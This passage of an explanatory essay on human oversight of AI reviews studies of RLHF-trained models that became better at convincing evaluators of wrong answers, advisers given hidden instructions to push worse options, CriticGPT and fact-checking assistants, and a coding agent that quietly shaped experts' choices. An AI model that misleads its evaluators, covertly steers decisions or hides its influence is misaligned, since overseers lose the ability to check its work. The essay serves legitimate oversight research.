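| Reading; predicted ratings of similar arguments | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading; predicted ratings from general chatbot users | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming; passing two simple tests | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, although barely more of it was correct. In the first row, their judgments were worse than chance.

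The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the fall. Laziness doesn't explain it either, at least among the programmers, who spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, and contradictions had helped people spot errors in Kim's experiment. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator tried.

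The programming result partly follows from how Wen and colleagues trained the model. They had seen evaluators rely on simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing two tests like these, and it unsurprisingly learned to pass them. The models were also small and are now old, and three minutes was too little time for evaluators to read the passage. But when the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem.

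A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than chance on Wen's models, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

In a later experiment, Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, such as an inferior fitness tracker. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers raised the odds of people preferring a worse option five- to eightfold, and that at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. Asking users whether an AI was helpful is therefore a poor way to learn whether it was. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading advisers, because the researchers told these ones to mislead.

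### How CriticGPT works

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. The training had four main steps:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
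2. The model wrote several critiques of the altered code. Each comment was attached to a quoted passage.
3. Contractors rated whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or included invented or trivial ones. They also ranked the critiques overall.
4. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and training pushed the critic toward critiques that would rank highly.

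The inserted bug gives raters a specific bug to look for in the critique. Without it, they would have to decide whether an unfamiliar complaint was valid and whether the critic had missed a more serious problem. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. For naturally occurring bugs, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time.

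Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. In 60% of comparisons, raters preferred these joint critiques to those written by people working alone. The joint critiques covered serious problems about as fully as CriticGPT's and much more fully than people's own. They contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than people's own. So the contractors seem to have helped mainly by removing bad objections, and they deleted comments more often than they added them.

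Both sets of bugs made the test easier than catching errors that people miss, because people had invented the inserted bugs and already caught the natural ones. A further experiment came closer to testing for missed errors by using ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor checked "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

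That comparison makes the critic look slightly better than it is, because the 24% comes only from answers it had objected to. Some contractors may also have believed a wrong objection. Still, the critic directed people to many answers they would now rate lower.

The least favorable result comes from difficult competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct and which was faulty, without running them. Critiques of both programs did not significantly help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the problems were too hard for the critic, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve them and the critic made only one attempt at each critique. They used an early version of the critic, so a stronger one might do better. But this was their most direct test of whether people reach the right verdict, and most of their other results concern the quality of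 the critiques.

### Thorough criticism and false alarms

A critic that makes more objections is more likely to mention the real bug and more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the model. Their program generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest

score = predicted quality + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favors longer critiques and, in signal detection terms, lowers the critic's threshold for objecting. People who edited the critiques got better results than any setting of λ could produce, because they could tell some of the good objections from the bad.

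McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would help reviewers most. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs have a serious bug, and that a reviewer needs five minutes to dismiss a false objection:

| | Brief critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs flagged (of 100) | 60 | 90 |
| Sound programs flagged (of 900) | 45 | 270 |
| Flags that are justified | 57% | 25% |
| Time spent on false flags | 3.75 hours | 22.5 hours |

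The thorough critic finds 30 more bugs, at about 38 minutes per additional bug. That time is easy to justify for a medical device but hard to justify for a school project. This comparison assumes that reviewers keep taking the flags seriously. If they accept 95% of the brief critic's justified flags but tire of the thorough critic and accept only 60% of its justified ones, they catch 57 bugs with the brief critic and 54 with the thorough one.

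One of CriticGPT's published critiques contains both a valid objection and an unfounded one. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, which is a real security hole. It also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, which the task allowed.

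### Evidence, verdicts and counter-arguments

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, compared kinds of AI assistant other than critics. Online workers judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

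The AI fact-checker alone judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and people alone judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Giving people those sentences and the AI the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different parts of the AI's work to separate groups of about 72 people each. The table compares each group's accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences with that of people who had no help.

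| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better (79% against 71%) | No clear change (64% against 62%) |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
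| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86% against 71%) | Worse |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The full package helped people most when the AI was right but harmed them when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Showing a verdict alone produced no clear change in overall accuracy, but it could still be harmful, because the groups were small and people who saw only a verdict did somewhat worse when it was wrong.

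Quoted evidence fits Fok and Weld's account of when explanations help, because a reader can check a quotation without trusting the model that chose it. The fact-checker could still select a misleading quotation, but its searches often turned up something useful even when its conclusion was wrong.

Combining the judgments of evidence-assisted people with the AI's confident verdicts reached 91.3%. Practice may explain much of that last improvement, because many of the same people took part in several rounds. By the final round they had improved so much that evidence no longer helped them significantly, and the full assistance, with verdicts and confidence, made them worse overall. An employer who tests an assistant on new staff could therefore keep using it long after it has started to make their judgments worse.

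The last row of the table is a simple form of debate in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Supporters hope that a false argument is easier to recognize when an opponent attacks it. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier studies found that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Many of those studies used short science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. In Jain's version, the two sides couldn't answer each other, and people may have ignored both.

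Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told evaluators that a model was usually but not always right. In one of two studies, showing evaluators arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy did not improve, so they were probably less accurate when the model was right. Counter-arguments may therefore mostly make people more willing to object, which could still be worthwhile where a missed error would have serious consequences.

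A milder way to show an alternative is to list the model's two most likely answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions that a model was unsure about. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's first choice was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, so the list gave people little help with the model's errors.

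*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results from legal review. Reviewers checked a series of requirements in cases where a court can rule against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Unassisted reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement, but reviewers who had its help did better than the assistant on most of them. Assisted reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unassisted reviewers had avoided. Breaking a judgment into separate requirements may have made the assistant's errors easier to see.

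### Experts who adopt the agent's preferences

The tasks in all these experiments had right answers. *Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, studied decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree. In this 2026 Anthropic trial, 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) analyzed data with a coding agent and had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory service.

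The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity. For each one, a coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent would favor, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The experts, who didn't know about the coin toss, chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would have been 50%.

A coin toss also decided which final recommendation the agent favored. The effect of this was weaker and could be due to chance. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the experts' recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent could therefore largely settle a decision without openly arguing for it, and someone who reviewed only the final recommendation would be unlikely to notice.

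Both options were defensible, so the experts didn't make errors by following the agent. The trial measured deference, some of which may have been sensible, because a good argument is a reason to choose one of two equal options. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

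Deference is a problem for oversight mainly because it is hard to detect afterward. When the experts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. An organization that asks several experts for independent opinions may get the same model's preference from several of them.

IT之家 reports that the researchers suggest having agents present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because experts in the trial who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

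### Where AI judgment is weak

Critics are easiest to train where someone can check whether an objection is right, as with a bug in a program. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on the much less definite question of which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

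With so few pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so it may have done little better than guessing. Models that were among the best at other tasks, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near 50%.

People also find these judgments hard. In the study, four researchers first scored the proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on only about 53% of comparisons. Afterward, they agreed on 68% of those where they felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair, so the higher agreement wasn't just partners persuading each other. Some disagreements disappeared because someone had misread a proposal.

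Keeping only the pairs with a large difference in score raised agreement to 77%. The benchmark therefore consists of the clearer cases, and the models still did poorly. The 77% figure is rough because it often combines one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where a single researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Agreement also doesn't show that the researchers were right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

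TASTE tests a model's verdicts rather than its ability to give reasons, which is a critic's job. A model that can't rank two proposals might still point out that one of them has no control group. But the results are a good reason not to replace a reviewer's overall opinion of a research plan with a model's.

### Whether a critic only moves the problem

People who can't judge a model's work may be unable to judge a critic's work either. This risk applies to CriticGPT because OpenAI trained it on human ratings, the same method that made Wen's models more persuasive. A critic trained this way could learn to write objections that sound clever even when they are wrong. A second critic could check the first, but people may be unable to judge its work too.

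The usual reply is that checking a specific objection is easier than searching for one. Someone who would have missed the flaw in the "/safedir" code can confirm it in a minute by imagining a folder called "/safedir-old". McAleese and colleagues' data partly support this. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug than on which critique was better overall. Contractors also removed some of the problems CriticGPT had invented.

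The reply works only for objections that a person can check. In the competition problems, critiques didn't help people find the faulty program. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test bugs spread across many lines of a program, which may be hard to explain even after a model finds them. They describe criticism as the first step of a longer procedure in which AI would also help people evaluate the critic. They say they don't know when a further step would be needed or whether it would work.

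A more serious gap is that people can check an objection but can't check silence. When a critic finds nothing, the reviewer may search less, as some readers did when mammography software left an image unmarked. Whether the pair beats the person alone then depends on three quantities. Let k be the share of errors that the critic points out, a the share of those objections that the reviewer accepts, and s the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer finds without help:

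catch rate of the pair = k × a + (1 − k) × s

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors when working alone, but only 10% of the errors that an AI critic misses, because those are harder and the reviewer looks less carefully when using a critic. If the critic points out 70% of errors and the reviewer accepts 90% of its correct objections, the pair catches 66%. If the critic points out only 30% and the reviewer accepts 80%, the pair catches 31%, which is less than the reviewer would catch alone.

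The critic may also share blind spots with the model it reviews, as Anthropic's classifier did with its testers. A critic from another developer, or one that works from the original sources without seeing the first model's argument, might share fewer. An organization can measure this risk by planting errors that it knows the critic misses, then comparing how often reviewers catch them with and without the critic.
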